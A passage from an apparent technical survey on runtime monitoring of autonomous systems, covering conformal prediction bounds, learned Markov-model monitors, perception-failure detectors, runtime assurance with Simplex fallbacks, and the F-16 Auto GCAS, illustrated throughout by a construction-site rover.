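Fisman and Sudit object that a violated verdict often comes too late to help, as it does when the rover brakes on wet clay. Their alternative, a runtime consultant, recommends the next actions that keep the best final score attainable. In one of their examples, the best attainable score drops from about 120 to about 10 once the system takes either of two steps, so the consultant recommends avoiding them. This works when the system chooses its next step from a list, but on a building site much of what happens next depends on other people, so the monitor needs a forecast.

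Forecasts are often wrong, and a monitor that relies on them has to allow for the error. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, calculate the allowance with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past forecasting errors into a bound on the next one. It has four steps:

1. Engineers train a forecaster on recorded runs. Given the trace so far, it predicts the readings that the formula still needs.
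2. They apply it to K further runs, the calibration runs, and compute an error for each one, which is the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. They sort the errors from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉, where δ is the failure probability they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the allowance, C.
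4. During operation, the monitor computes the predicted robustness and subtracts C. If the result is above zero, it reports that the goal will hold, with confidence 1−δ.

With K = 199 and δ = 0.05, the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so C is the 190th smallest error. If the new run is of the same kind as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order. So it has a 190 in 200 chance of being among the lowest 190, and therefore no larger than C.

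Suppose at second 2 the forecaster predicts speeds of 0.5 and 0.3 m/s for the next two seconds. The predicted robustness for that moment is 0.2. If C is 0.15, the lower bound is 0.05, and the monitor reports that the rover will slow down in time. If C is 0.25, the bound is −0.05, which means the forecaster isn't accurate enough to rule out failure, not that it predicts failure.

The number of calibration runs limits the confidence engineers can ask for. They need at least 19 runs for δ = 0.05, 999 for δ = 0.001, and 999,999 for a failure probability of one in a million. The method is therefore better suited to warning about fairly common problems than to proving that rare disasters won't happen.

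### What the 95% refers to

With ρ for the actual robustness and ρ̂ for the predicted one, the guarantee is

P( ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C ) ≥ 1 − δ

It holds for any forecaster, since a bad one produces a large C, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. But it does assume that the calibration runs and the new run are independent draws from the same distribution, so conditions during operation have to resemble those during calibration.

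The probability applies to the whole procedure, including the choice of calibration runs. An unlucky set of 199 runs can give a C that is too small. If the errors have a continuous distribution, the bound's true success rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

The 95% is also an average over runs in all conditions, so it can overstate how reliably the bound holds for a worker who meets the rover in the rain. If one day in six is wet, a 95% average could mean that the bound holds in 99% of runs on dry days but only 75% on wet days.

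The formula implies that, in at most 5% of all runs, the monitor reports that the goal will hold and the goal then fails. This does not mean that 95% of the monitor's positive reports are right. If the monitor makes such a report in only one run in ten, up to half of its positive reports could be false. Lindemann and colleagues say that their probabilities are unconditional, but a reader who sees "95% confidence" on a screen is likely to apply it to the report in front of them. Engineers can separately count how often positive reports turn out to be wrong.

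Finally, the guarantee covers only one forecast, at one chosen moment in each run. A rover that issues ten forecasts a second makes 600 a minute, and the chance that at least one of the bounds fails can be well above 5%. To cover every forecast in a run, engineers can rank the calibration runs by their largest error. Hoxha and colleagues offer a guarantee of this kind, which holds at all times in a run simultaneously, and a weaker one for a moment picked at random.

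### The first experiments

The 2022 experiments used simulators. In one, Lindemann and colleagues predicted whether an F-16 manoeuvring to avoid the ground would stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. They trained a neural network on 1,520 runs and calibrated it on 5,680. With δ = 0.05, the bound held in 96 of 100 test runs, and none of the runs that the monitor had predicted to be safe went below 750 m.

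In the other, a car drove round a long left-hand bend under two different controllers, with 200 calibration runs for each. For the goal of staying near the middle of the lane, the bound held in 95 of 100 test runs with each controller. For the goal of returning to the middle after drifting away, it held in 98 runs with one controller and 92 with the other. The 92 isn't much evidence against the guarantee, because a bound that holds 95% of the time would hold in 92 or fewer of 100 runs about one time in eight. A sample of 100 runs is also too small to confirm the 95% rate precisely.

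A single number for the whole formula doesn't show which part of the goal is at risk. Lindemann and colleagues also tried putting an error margin around each predicted state and taking the worst case inside it. An engineer could then see, for instance, that the doubtful part is the speed at second 4. But the margins must all hold at once, so this version divides δ by the number of steps. With 200 steps and δ = 0.05, each step gets 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The car experiment had too few runs for this, unlike the F-16 experiment.

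### When operation stops resembling calibration

The rover's engineers will probably calibrate on a test track or in a simulator, and then send the rover to a site where the ground, the light and the people are different. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, extend the method to cover a limited change of this kind. They assume that engineers know an upper limit, ε, on how far the operating distribution is from the calibration distribution. One way to measure this is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With this measure, the formulas simplify to a change of rank:

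⌈(K+1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

With K = 199 and δ = 0.05, a shift of ε = 0.02 moves C from the 190th smallest error to the 194th, and a shift of 0.045 moves it to the largest. Once ε reaches δ, the required allowance is infinite, however many calibration runs there are, because a shift of 0.05 could mean that one run in 20 is of a kind that never occurred in calibration, such as driving on wet clay. The calibration data contain no information about errors in those runs.

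Zhao and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that must show a box to a human inspector before putting it down. Their safety rule resembles the rover's and limits the box's speed to 0.6 m/s when it is within 0.9 m of the inspector. To create a shift, they moved the box's 20 cm starting square one centimetre along both axes. The old and new squares overlap by only about 90%, so the total variation distance between the starting positions is almost 0.1. An engineer using that figure could not have obtained any bound at 95% confidence.

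They asked for 80% confidence instead and measured the shift in the forecasting errors, which can't be larger than the shift in the runs. The shift in errors was 0.051 for the version that produces a single number. In a simpler test with artificial noise added to an aircraft's altitude, the adjusted bound reached the 80% target and the original bound fell short. Zhao and colleagues also avoid dividing δ between time steps by scaling the error at each step by its typical size and calibrating on the largest scaled error in each run.

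However, they measured these shifts using hundreds of runs from the new conditions, which engineers don't have before deployment. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter in practice, which makes the guarantee conditional on a guess. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the same adjusted bound to a logic that covers relations in space as well as time, and it also requires a limit on the shift.

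*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems. It uses "no distribution shift" as an example of how an assumption connects a mathematical result to a real machine. If the distribution does shift, the confidence figure from conformal monitoring is no longer reliable. In Jackson's formula, "no distribution shift" belongs with the domain assumptions D.

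The rover can check this assumption as it works. A few seconds after each forecast, the window closes and the monitor can calculate the actual robustness, so it can count how often the error was larger than C. If that happens in 15 of the last 100 encounters instead of about five, something has changed since calibration. The check needs dozens of encounters to tell a real change from chance, so it gives no protection during the first ones.

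### Changing the goal without a new calibration

The ranked errors are specific to one formula, so if the site manager adds a condition to the slowing-down goal, the engineers can keep the forecaster but have to recalculate C. Hoxha and colleagues avoid this recalculation by calibrating a set of building blocks, which are short past-time formulas such as "at least 0.8 m away throughout the last two seconds" or "slow at some point in the last two seconds". A neural network estimates the blocks' scores from camera images, and one calibration bounds the errors for all of them.

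Operators can then join the blocks in any combination of "and" and "or". "And" takes the minimum of the blocks' scores and "or" takes the maximum, and neither can enlarge an error. If two scores are each at most 0.1 too high, so are their minimum and maximum. The bound for the blocks therefore covers every combination, including those not anticipated at calibration. Hoxha and colleagues prove that, for decoders of this simple kind, no representation with less information than the blocks' scores is enough.

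An alternative network estimates only current values, such as distance and speed, and the monitor assembles the history from them. This network has an easier task, and at a simulated crossroads with pedestrians it gave tighter bounds for goals that depend on a short history. For goals that depend on a longer history, estimating the blocks directly gave bounds up to four times tighter. Both versions met their guarantee on Waymo recordings of real driving.

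### Monitors built on learned Markov models

A conformal bound averages over all kinds of runs, but the site manager may want to know how likely a violation is in the next few seconds, given the readings from the last few. To estimate this, a monitor needs a model of how the situation develops.

A hidden Markov model is a common choice. It consists of a set of states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The states are hidden because the monitor receives only the readings. Suppose that, after a few blurred readings, the model gives an 80% probability that a worker is standing still and a 20% probability that they are walking towards the rover. If the chance of the worker coming within 0.8 m of the rover in the next two seconds is 1% in the first case and 30% in the second, the risk is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 6.8%.

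Estimates of these probabilities can be badly wrong when they are based on only a few observations. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) therefore learn a range for each transition probability. Their monitor reports the highest risk that any model within these ranges would give. If the 30% in the example were a range from 20% to 50%, the monitor would report a risk of 10.8%.

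Each range starts wide and narrows as data come in. Suppose the range for "a standing worker starts to walk" begins at 0.01 to 0.99, with the weight of ten observations. If the learner then observes 90 standing workers and nine start to walk, the range becomes 0.09 to 0.19. If it instead observes 900 and 90 start to walk, the range becomes 0.10 to 0.11. Ranges for rare situations stay wide, which keeps the reported risk high there. The learner also collects extra runs near traces where the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, rather than in situations it has already covered well.

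Skurka and colleagues compare each monitor with an ideal one that has the true probabilities but the same noisy readings. If the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges, their monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal one. But they prove that the ranges converge on the true values only as the amount of data grows without limit, and only if the model has the right states. The evidence that the monitor is cautious after a finite number of runs comes from experiments.

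That evidence is fairly good on small problems. In a benchmark where one robot tracks another, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, usually slightly, while the version with ranges almost always overestimated it. On a problem designed to include very rare situations, the ordinary model sometimes rated high-risk traces as low-risk. A conformal monitor did much worse than either model, but its design differed from that of Lindemann and colleagues, and Skurka and colleagues attribute its poor results to its being meant for systems without random behaviour. The comparison therefore doesn't show which general approach is better.

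The monitor with ranges is more cautious but slower. On a robot benchmark with 2,161 states, it took 20 ms to estimate a risk, while the ordinary model took 1.8 ms. Either would be fast enough for a rover that takes ten readings a second. Model size is a more serious limit. On a model of an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal, and the run on a version with 21,520 states didn't finish within 12 hours.

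A model of a building site is much larger. On a grid of 50 by 50 squares, the rover and a single worker can each be in any of 2,500 places, which makes 6.25 million combinations before the model includes speed or wet ground. Engineers could shrink the model by keeping only the distance between the two and how fast it is closing, but a reduced model can leave out something important. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables from the learner in a test based on snakes and ladders, even the monitor with ranges underestimated the risk for some traces.

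## Monitoring goals that depend on learned perception

The construction-site rover can measure its distance from an object with a range sensor, but it needs its camera to tell a worker from a pallet. Suppose the site manager asks it to stay at least 0.8 m from objects and 2 m from people. A neural network trained on labelled photographs picks out the people in each camera image, and the monitor checks the distance to the nearest one.

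A worker is kneeling 1.2 m from the rover, half hidden by dust, and the network misses him. The nearest person it detects is 7 m away. The true robustness of the goal is −0.8 m, but the monitor computes 5 m and reports "satisfied". The rover's path planner uses the same list of detected people, so the error that misleads the monitor may also cause the rover to drive even closer to the worker.

The large margin does not ensure that the verdict is correct. Under Donzé and Maler's guarantee, a verdict with a robustness of 5 m stays correct as long as every reading is off by less than 5 m. Missing one worker changed the reading from 1.2 m to 7 m, an error of 5.8 m, which exceeds that limit.

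### What the detector's own output can reveal

Detectors attach a confidence score to each object they report, but a person the detector misses may have no score, so distrusting low scores can fail to catch the error. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor that raised an alarm when the highest score in a frame was low. The monitor did worse than guessing, probably because frames with missed objects tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame is more likely to contain at least one high score.

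Changes over time are more informative. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) monitored a simulated car's detector with a rule that its confidence must exceed 0.8 in at least 90% of frames for any pedestrian within 30 m. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or obstructions, the monitor caught 29 of the detector's 31 failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

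In one of the failures, the car turned into a low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor caught this because the software had been tracking the pedestrian before the glare. It would have had nothing to compare if the pedestrian had first appeared during the glare. In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a further rule against this, but the rule requires the object's true class, which is available in a simulator but not on the road.

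The detection rate also somewhat overstates the monitor's performance, because Yang and Wang used the monitor's own rule to define a failure. One of the 29 failures was a brief drop in confidence for a pedestrian behind a mailbox, but the detector never lost the pedestrian.

### Predicting whether conditions suit the detector

Another approach is to monitor whether the detector is fit for the current conditions. An early example is MoDALAS (2023), a framework that Langford and colleagues demonstrated on a 1.1 m rover. It uses a second neural network, called a behaviour oracle, to predict how much the conditions reduce the detector's recall (the share of real objects it finds).

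To train the oracle, a program adds simulated rain, dust clouds and lens flares of varying strength to test images. It measures the detector's recall with and without each effect, and sorts the effects into three categories by the loss. The oracle then learns to predict the category from the camera image alone. The goal model includes the two worse categories as obstacles, each with a goal that applies when the obstacle occurs:

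| Predicted loss of recall | Category | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Little impact | Continue as normal |
| 5% to 10% | Degraded | Slow down and keep further from objects |
| Over 10% | Compromised | Stop |

When a truck raises dust in front of the rover, the oracle's output changes to "degraded", which triggers the lower speed and wider berth described earlier. In another scenario, sunlight reflecting off a parked vehicle's windscreen causes a lens flare. The output changes to "compromised", and the software sets the top speed to zero until the flare disappears.

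The oracle should do better than the detector on the same degraded image, because recognising a dust cloud is easier than recognising a worker inside one. The category is one more value in the state vector, so the goal model can handle it in the same way as tyre pressure.

However, MoDALAS is a demonstration, and its developers reported no error rate for the oracle on the rover. If the oracle outputs "little impact" in thick dust, the rover continues at full speed. The developers also trained the oracle on only the three disturbances they simulated, so its prediction for others, such as wet plaster splashed onto the lens, is unknown.

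The categories measure a loss relative to clear conditions, so they can hide a detector that already performs poorly in those conditions. If the detector finds 80% of people in clear weather and 77% in light rain, the rain has "little impact", although the detector now misses almost one person in four. Because the oracle learns average losses for types of disturbance, it doesn't predict whether the detector has missed someone in the current image.

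### Predicting the misses themselves

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict whether a detector has missed anyone in a photograph. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. It learns to turn these into two vectors that point in similar directions if the detector found everyone and in different directions if it missed someone. In operation, a wide angle between the vectors triggers an alarm.

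The detector found 64.3% of the people in ordinary test photographs. When the monitor's threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. The monitor identifies many of the images in which the detector has missed people, but it doesn't find those people itself.

The gain was much smaller in unfamiliar conditions. For photographs with rain, snow or fog, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar types of image, including bad weather, cartoons and tattoos, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The results support Zimmermann and colleagues' conclusion that their method reaches 85% on familiar images, but not their conclusion that it does so on novel ones. This monitor would therefore help a rover least in the conditions where the rover's detector is weakest.

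### Goals about what an image resembles

Engineers can also write goals that don't need a detector. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, state goals about embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from images. Similar scenes tend to have embeddings that are close together. An engineer supplies one or more reference images of a situation, and the monitor measures how far the current image is from the nearest of them:

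δ(z) = min ‖z − g‖ over all reference embeddings g

Here z is the embedding of the current image. The predicate "this looks like the reference situation" holds if δ(z) is at most a threshold ε, and its robustness is ε − δ(z). Embedding temporal logic combines such predicates with "always", "eventually" and "until", as LTL does. These operators have no time limits, so the logic can express "the gripper lets go after it grasps" but not "within two seconds".

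In a worked example, the goal is that a robot's gripper never grasps an object. The reference images show the object before the grasp, and ε is 0.409.

| Frame | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest reference | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| Robustness | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.006 | −0.019 |

"Always" takes the minimum, −0.019, so the trace violates the goal at frame 15, where the gripper has grasped the object. (The last value differs slightly from 0.409 − 0.427, presumably because of rounding.) The margin shrinks with each frame before the violation, which could serve as a warning. But no simple formula converts a margin of 0.006 into millimetres, and an engineer can't check it by measuring a distance or work out how much dust would reverse the verdict.

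The threshold therefore has to come from data. Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to set it, both based on recorded runs in which the true situation is known. One maximises F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when both recall and precision (the share of positive reports that are correct) are high. The other uses conformal prediction. It takes the largest distance among the frames in each calibration run where the situation truly holds, then ranks these distances across runs to choose ε. If a new run resembles the calibration runs, there is a probability of, say, 90% that the predicate will recognise every frame in that run where the situation holds.

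This guarantee is useful for a predicate that describes a danger, such as "a person is close", but harmful for "the path is clear". A threshold loose enough to recognise every clear path will also accept some paths with a worker on them.

Kapoor and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car, where they could compare each verdict with the car's true position. For a zone that the car had to avoid, the threshold that maximised F1 gave a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.69, so the monitor missed 6% of the frames in the zone and 31% of its alarms were false. The conformal threshold, which is meant to favour recall, lowered recall slightly for this zone, to 0.92, but raised it from 0.83 to 0.93 for a goal location.

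In three simulated robot-arm tasks, the method averaged an F1 of 0.817, against 0.790 and 0.751 for the two baselines, which measure how far an image's embedding is from those of successful runs. On five recordings of real robots, it averaged 0.813, against 0.390 for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of how current vision-language models would perform.

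The method also put the stages of a task in the right order in all 15 additional real recordings, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The predicate for "the gripper has released the object" had a recall of 1.0 but a precision of only 0.162, because an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. The reported figures imply that the predicate was true in nearly every frame. Every recording contained a grasp followed by a release, so a monitor that always reported a release would have got the order right whenever it detected the grasp.

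For the rover, this approach removes the detector but still depends on a learned network. If the network produces almost the same embedding for a dust cloud with a worker inside as for an empty one, no threshold can separate the two.

### One network for many goals

Hoxha and colleagues also estimate their reusable building blocks from images, but they express goals in terms of physical quantities. In the experiments, the blocks cover seven quantities, such as the clearance in front of the vehicle. For each quantity, the network estimates an "always" score and an "at some point" score over each of five time windows, for a total of 70 scores. The alternative network estimates only the seven current values.

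The crossroads experiment used 5,000 simulated runs for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The experiment on Waymo's driving data used 50,000, 1,066 and 567 scenarios for the same purposes. Both used overhead images of 64 by 64 pixels. A program drew the Waymo images from the recorded scenarios, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where a camera misses a pedestrian.

The baseline is very cautious because it estimates each quantity separately and allows for errors in all of them at once. At the crossroads, for a goal about front clearance over the last 17 readings, it certified only 36.2% of moments as safe. The network that estimates current values certified 60.0%, and the one that estimates the blocks certified 87.4%.

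Certifying more moments can also mean certifying more unsafe ones. One of the Waymo safety goals held at 96% of moments, and the three monitors, all calibrated for 90% confidence, performed as follows:

| Monitor | Moments certified as safe | Unsafe moments wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the blocks | 85.0% | 31.9% |
| Estimates current values | 71.9% | 10.4% |
| Baseline | 30.5% | 1.9% |

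The monitor that estimates the blocks was right in 98.5% of its certifications, yet it certified almost a third of the moments when the goal was violated. The 90% guarantee allows this because it is an average over all moments. Only 4% of moments were unsafe, so the bound could fail at every one of them and still hold more than 90% of the time. With the stricter calibration, which covers every moment in a run at once, neither network certified any unsafe moment. The share of moments certified for this goal fell to 52.0% for the blocks and 46.1% for current values.

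### Unfamiliar inputs and second sensors

An out-of-distribution detector measures how unfamiliar an input is relative to a network's training data. It might use the network's confidence, or the distance between the input's internal representation and those of familiar inputs. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* explains that ranking such a score against held-out familiar data can limit the false alarm rate. Unlike the oracle in MoDALAS, the detector doesn't need a simulated example of each disturbance, so it might flag the wet plaster.

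Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that a system can operate safely in situations it has never met, although its safety case no longer covers them. For example, a rover that has never met a purple cement mixer can still drive round one.

A detector can also fail on familiar images. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested three standard out-of-distribution methods on ordinary photographs, the detector's recall in the accepted images was between 65.1% and 65.5%, barely above the 64.3% it achieved with no monitor. Most of the people it missed were in images that looked normal. The methods did better on some unusual types of image, and two of the methods beat Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor on sketches.

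According to *Detecting What Matters* (2025), an object detector may miss an unfamiliar object or mistake it for a familiar one with too much confidence. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes methods that score each detected object. These methods cannot score a person the detector misses.

A second sensor can reveal an object that the camera's detector has missed. Yatbaz and colleagues caution that extra sensors are not always worth their cost if they serve only for monitoring, but the rover already has a range sensor. Its engineers could require it to stay 2 m from everything that the camera hasn't positively identified as an object. The rover would then stay 2 m from the kneeling worker even though the detector missed him. However, it would also have to stay 2 m from every unrecognised pallet, and the rule would still fail if the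 detector confidently labelled the worker as a pallet.

The benefit also depends on whether the sensors fail together. If the camera's detector misses 10% of workers and the range sensor misses 2%, independent errors would leave 0.2% of workers undetected by both. But if thick dust causes all of the range sensor's misses and also hides those workers from the camera, 2% go undetected by both.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

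Most of these monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A more sensitive threshold catches more of the detector's errors but also raises more false alarms. The monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built shows how steep the price can be. It reads the internal signals of a detector for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and uses four successive frames to predict whether the detector has missed a road user ahead. The detector missed at least one in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. The published rates work out roughly as follows:

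| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False-alarm rate in other frames | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,219 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 734 | 2,561 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 872 | 3,872 |

At the most sensitive of these settings, the monitor raises an alarm in 79% of all frames, and only 18% of the alarms are correct. Flagging every frame as containing a miss would be correct 15% of the time. Using four frames instead of one did help, since the same kind of monitor had a false-alarm rate of 81.8% with a single frame. Yatbaz and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and the monitor as a low-cost supervisory signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

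Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, measured the trade-off between undetected hazardous misses and needless alarms in monitors that predict when a car's detector will miss a stopped car ahead. A neural network left hazardous misses undetected in only 0.09% of images but raised needless alarms in 77%. Their own monitor, which uses readable rules about weather, time of day and image quality, raised needless alarms in 3% of images and caught none of the hazardous misses. They attribute the lack of improvement to having already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. That explanation may be correct, but the test gives no evidence that the monitor makes the car safer.

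Some missed detections matter more than others. In Salvi and colleagues' scenario, the software keeps tracking a stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and a crash follows after five more misses. Engineers could therefore have the rover react only after several consecutive alarms, which would filter out isolated false ones. However, this would delay the response to a real miss, and it wouldn't filter out a false alarm that lasts as long as the dust does.

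The right threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. A rover can tolerate many false alarms if each one only slows it down, but if it stops for every one, it might not deliver its tools. Yang and Wang note that braking suddenly on a road for no reason is itself dangerous.

### Assuring the monitor

The errors of a monitor that learns from data need the same scrutiny as the detector's. Salvi and colleagues raise this objection to behaviour oracles, which use one opaque network to evaluate another. Readable rules partly address the objection, because an engineer can inspect a rule that excludes dark city streets at night and decide whether it makes sense. However, Salvi and colleagues' results show that a monitor can be easy to understand and still miss important errors.

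Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat the accuracy of an out-of-distribution detector as a measure of system safety. A monitor that is right 99% of the time may still be inadequate if the remaining 1% includes serious hazards.

Zimmermann and colleagues designed their monitor to raise an alarm when it receives an input it can't interpret, which is a sensible principle. Two random vectors with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a meaningless input should produce a wide angle and trigger an alarm. But in their tests on unfamiliar types of image, the detector found only about a third of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Real unfamiliar images evidently don't behave like random vectors, so the principle still needs testing on the kinds of input the rover will receive.

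Evidence that a monitor works also applies only to the versions tested. A monitor trained on one detector's mistakes may be wrong about the next version, which makes different mistakes, so engineers need to retest the two together after every update to either.

They can collect some of this evidence during operation. If the detector first reports a worker at 3 m who must have been in view since 8 m, the software can check in the recording whether the monitor raised an alarm in the meantime. The number of missed alarms found this way is only a lower limit on the monitor's failures, because it leaves out every worker the detector never found.

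## Acting when a goal is threatened

Even if the rover's sensors are accurate and its monitor is always right, the rover can still hit something if the alarm comes too late. In the earlier pallet example, the rover needed 1 m to stop from 2 m/s on dry ground, braking at 2 m/s². That distance left out the 0.3 s the software takes to read the sensor, evaluate the goal and apply the brakes, during which the rover travels another 0.6 m. To keep the 0.8 m clearance as well, the monitor must raise the alarm when the pallet is 2.4 m away. If it waits until the gap is 0.8 m, its "violated" verdict is correct, but the rover hits the pallet at about 1.8 m/s.

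For a required clearance c, speed v, delay τ and deceleration a, the alarm distance is

c + vτ + v²/2a

| Situation | Alarm distance |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s on dry ground | 1.35 m |
| 2 m/s on dry ground | 2.4 m |
| 2 m/s on wet clay, braking at 1 m/s² | 3.4 m |
| 2 m/s on dry ground, with a worker walking towards the rover at 1.4 m/s | 4.2 m |

The last row is larger because the worker walks another 1.8 m during the 1.3 s that the rover takes to stop. A monitor that forecasts violations has to look at least 1.3 s ahead.

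### States from which the fallback still works

A fallback is a simpler, trusted behaviour, such as braking to a stop, that takes over when a goal is threatened. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that obey a limit now from states in which the machine can continue to obey it. In the paper's example, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall hasn't hit it yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash.

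The rover's recoverable states are those with h ≥ 0, where

h = d − 0.8 − vτ − v²/2a

and d is the distance to the pallet. This is the distance to spare from the earlier braking example, with the delay added. Control engineers call a set of states forward invariant under a controller if the machine, once inside the set, stays there for as long as that controller is in charge. They look for such a set within the states that obey the limit.

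The set of states from which a system can recover depends on its fallback. A rover that can swerve as well as brake may recover from states in which braking alone would fail.

Simple formulas like this one are rare. For a more complex machine, the software can simulate the fallback from the current state and check that every simulated state obeys the limit and that the last one is safe to remain in, such as standing still. If the grip or the clearance changes, the software only needs new parameters. However, Hobbs and colleagues note that longer simulations can be more sensitive to noise. The alternative is to calculate the set of recoverable states in advance, which reduces computation during operation, but the methods for doing so may leave out many of those states.

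### Choosing among prepared responses

Stopping is often more drastic than necessary. Engineers can prepare several adaptation tactics, each with a precondition that must be true before it starts, a list of actions, and a postcondition that should be true when it ends. The rover's lower speed and wider berth in dust are one example. For the pallet, two of the tactics might be:

| Tactic | Precondition | Postcondition |
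|---|---|---|
| Slow to 1 m/s | Gap of at least 2.7 m, brakes working | Speed of 1 m/s, with room left to stop |
| Stop | Gap of at least 2.4 m, brakes working | Speed of zero, at least 0.8 m from the pallet |

When the monitor finds a threatened goal, the software discards the tactics whose preconditions are false. It then picks a remaining tactic whose postcondition restores the goal with the least harm to other goals. It runs the tactic's actions and checks the postcondition. If the postcondition doesn't become true in time, the software tries another tactic.

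Engineers have to prove that each tactic reaches its postcondition from every state that meets its precondition, and that the postcondition and the domain assumptions together guarantee the goal. They also have to leave room for a second attempt, so the gentler tactic needs the larger gap. Slowing to 1 m/s takes 1.35 m, including the delay. If the pallet is still in the way, a second decision and a full stop take another 0.55 m. Adding the 0.8 m clearance gives a total gap of 2.7 m.

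### Handing control to a trusted controller

In the Simplex design, an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified normally drives the machine, and a simpler, verified controller takes over near the edge of the recoverable set. The switching rule is

- if h > ε, use the advanced controller's command;
- otherwise, use the fallback's command.

The margin ε must cover the worst the advanced controller can do before the fallback takes effect. The 2.4 m alarm distance assumes the rover holds its speed during the 0.3 s delay. If the advanced controller is accelerating at 1 m/s², the rover reaches 2.3 m/s before it starts to brake, and it needs almost 2 m to stop. So the switch must happen at about 2.8 m, which makes ε roughly 0.4 m.

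Engineers must prove that the fallback can keep the machine within its limits from every recoverable state, and that the switch to the fallback always happens while the machine is still in one of those states. They don't have to prove anything about the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore update this controller without repeating the safety proof, but still recommend having some confidence in the controller.

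The fallback can be less capable than the advanced controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* lists emergency braking, a safe hover and restricted-speed operation as possible fallbacks. But the proof still assumes that the monitor has the machine's correct state. If the camera misses the kneeling worker and h includes only the objects the camera detects, the monitor never switches to the fallback.

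### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness during a turn at almost 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

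Automatic ground collision avoidance is the best-known fielded example of the approach, with a human pilot in place of the advanced controller. The software monitors the aircraft's position, orientation and velocity relative to the terrain. According to Wetsig in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, it relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. It continually predicts the path of a recovery and acts at the last instant, which Air Force Reserve Command defines as the moment the predicted trajectory touches the terrain profile. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain. Acting this late matters because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an earlier trigger would interrupt manoeuvres they could have completed safely.

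Air Combat Command reports that development and testing included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues, who work at the Air Force laboratory that helped develop it, report in *Responsible (use of) AI* (2023) that it had saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by November 2023. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said it had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

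For comparison, Edwards Air Force Base counts 34 crashes of US Air Force F-16s into terrain between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies. But calculating its success rate would also require the number of crashes it failed to prevent, and the count of saves excludes needless recoveries.

Auto GCAS also has an easier task than the rover. The ground doesn't move, the Air Force can map it in advance, and one manoeuvre is usually enough. Avoiding other aircraft is harder because each aircraft needs to know where the others are. Wetsig describes a combined system that passed its flight tests in 2017 but still lacked a suitable encrypted data link several years later.

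### A learned system for taxiing

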